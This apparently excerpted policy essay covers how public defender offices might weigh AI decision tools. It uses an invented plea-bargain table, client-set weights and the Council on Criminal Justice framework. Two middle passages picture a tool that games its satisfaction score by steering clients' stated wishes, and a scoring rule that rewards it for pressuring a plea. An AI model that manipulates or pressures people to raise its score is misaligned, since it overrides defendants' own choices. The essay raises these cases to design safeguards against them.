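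In the table, a felony conviction carries an 80% chance of deportation, and the 120 days count toward the one-year sentence. If he goes to trial, he therefore spends an average of (120 + 365) ÷ 2, or about 243 days, in custody. The numbers are invented, and bold marks the best result on each measure.

| Measure | Felony plea | Misdemeanor plea | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the case ends | **0** | 14 | 120 |
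| Days in jail before the case ends | **0** | 14 | 120 |
| Average total days in jail from now | **0** | 60 | 243 |
| Plea discount | **100%** | 67% | none |
| Hours of the lawyer's time | **2** | 6 | 60 |
| Convicted of anything | 100% | 100% | **50%** |
| Convicted of a felony | 100% | **0%** | 50% |
| Deported | 80% | **0%** | 40% |

The felony plea ranks first on five of the eight measures, so a tool that picked the option with the most first places would recommend it. But those five mostly reward the same thing, getting out of jail and closing the case quickly. Adding more measures of that kind would make the recommendation look better supported without adding any information. A client satisfaction survey would probably favor the felony plea too if it were given on release from jail, but not if it were given at the deportation hearing.

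If the man most wants to stay in the country, he should take the misdemeanor. If he is innocent and can't bear to say he is guilty, he should go to trial. A good lawyer would also look for options that aren't in the table, such as getting him released so he can wait for trial at home.

### Fixed weights or the client's own

The simplest way to combine measures is a fixed score that treats every client alike. An office might count each day in jail as 1 point and a deportation as 365 points, so lower totals are better. The felony plea scores 0.8 × 365 = 292 points, the misdemeanor plea scores 60, and the trial scores about 243 + 146 = 389. The misdemeanor plea has the lowest total, which is the correct result for someone who wants to stay in the country.

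Another client in the same position might be planning to move back to his home country and be willing to serve at most 30 days in jail to avoid deportation. For him, the felony plea carries a penalty of only 24 points. A tool with the office's fixed weights would still recommend the misdemeanor, and he would spend 60 days in jail to avoid a deportation he hardly minds.

Letting each client set the weights, as in the earlier formula, fixes this. If a client cares only about jail and deportation, and would serve 75 days to avoid deportation, the two pleas are equally good for him, because 0.8 × 75 = 60. Trial makes sense under this formula only for a client who also cares a great deal about the conviction itself. If he dislikes felony and misdemeanor convictions equally, he would have to be willing to serve at least 14 months to avoid a conviction.

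If a tool helps set each client's weights and is scored on how well the result matches his wishes, it can get a high score by steering him toward wishes that are easy to satisfy. "Do you want to go home today?" and "Would you give up living here to get out two months sooner?" describe the same plea but are likely to get opposite answers. The risk is serious because AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments. Someone other than the tool should record what the client wants before he sees any recommendation, and developers should not train the tool on answers it drew out itself.

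Clients also change their minds. After three nights in jail, the man may choose the felony plea, then reconsider after a call with his wife. If the offer stays open, waiting a day means one more day in jail. Suppose that on reflection he would serve five years, or 1,825 days, to avoid deportation. The felony plea is then a loss of 1,460 points and the misdemeanor a loss of 60, so choosing the felony would be as bad for him as 1,400 extra days in jail. Even a 1% chance that he will change his mind justifies the extra day, since 1% of 1,400 is 14 days. An office should judge the result by what he wanted just before the plea, after he had advice and time to think, and ask him again months later as a check.

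### Firm limits and separate results

Any weighted score, even one that uses the client's own weights, lets enough small gains offset a serious wrong. If a score subtracts 5 points for pressuring a client to plead but adds more than 5 for the 20 days in jail the plea saves, the tool scores higher by pressuring him. Firm limits prevent this. The client decides whether to plead, and the tool may not pressure him or recommend anything he has ruled out. An office can test a tool on invented clients before using it with real ones, and reject it if it breaks these limits, however good its other results are.

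For tools that pass, the office can report several results side by side, including time in custody, the most serious conviction, pleas that put a client at risk of deportation, and the share of clients who got what they had said mattered most. This could make it hard for a county board to choose between two tools, because with five or six measures, each tool may do better on some.

Often the board can compare two tools without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose one tool saves an average of 5 days in jail per client, and the other prevents one deportation per 100 clients. Over 100 clients, the first tool saves 500 days, so the board only has to decide whether one deportation is worse than a total of 500 days in jail, or about 16 months. If nearly everyone thinks it is, the exact weight doesn't matter. It is harder to know whether the second tool prevents deportations, because they are rare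 and a single office may not have enough cases to tell.

Reporting results separately can also help managers avoid blame, because almost any tool will look good on at least one measure. Offices can limit this by deciding which results to report, and how to define them, before the test starts.

### A framework for deciding whether to use a tool

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) combines evidence in a similar way. It covers the whole justice system and comes from a task force of judges, police leaders, technologists, advocates and formerly incarcerated people. An office first defines the problem and how it will measure success, then asks six questions, including whether the tool makes decisions about liberty without real human review, weakens someone's right to contest a decision, or strips people of all agency. If any answer is yes and the office can't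 fix that, it should not use the tool.

After that, the office rates the tool's risk and its potential benefit as either low or substantial. It judges the benefit by improvement over current practice, the quality of the evidence, support from the people affected, and cost. The framework has no formula for combining these factors. When they conflict, the team uses its judgment and records which factors it weighted most and why. The Council on Criminal Justice advises skepticism about claims without independent evidence and gives less credit for efficiency that benefits the organization while other people bear the risk. By that standard, closing cases faster does not by itself establish much benefit to defendants.

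Nearly every tool for defense casework would probably count as substantial risk under the framework, because the warning signs include influence on pleas and the use of sensitive personal data, which even a video search tool needs. For these tools, the framework recommends independent testing, a comparison with alternatives that don't use AI, a pilot of at least six months and a full reassessment every year. It also recommends a new assessment after a major update, and suggests that contracts let the agency refuse updates that change the risk. Its examples of uses an office might ban for general-purpose chatbots include making recommendations about a person's liberty and communicating with the people affected.

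This would be a lot of work for a small defender's office. The framework also fits defenders imperfectly, because it has detailed guidance for police, courts, prisons and community organizations but no separate section for defense lawyers, whom it groups with advocates and community representatives. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) partly fills the gap with a hypothetical case about public defenders who use general-purpose AI for research, drafting and evidence review.

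The advice on record-keeping needs the most adaptation. Under the framework, agencies should record each override of the AI and the reason for it, and publish regular reports on how often and why overrides happen. That makes sense for a police department. In a defender's office, though, a lawyer might note that she rejected the tool's advice to accept a plea because the alibi witness seemed convincing, and a prosecutor who read that note would learn how the defense sees its case. The office could keep such notes in the confidential client file and publish only office-wide totals, after the cases have closed.
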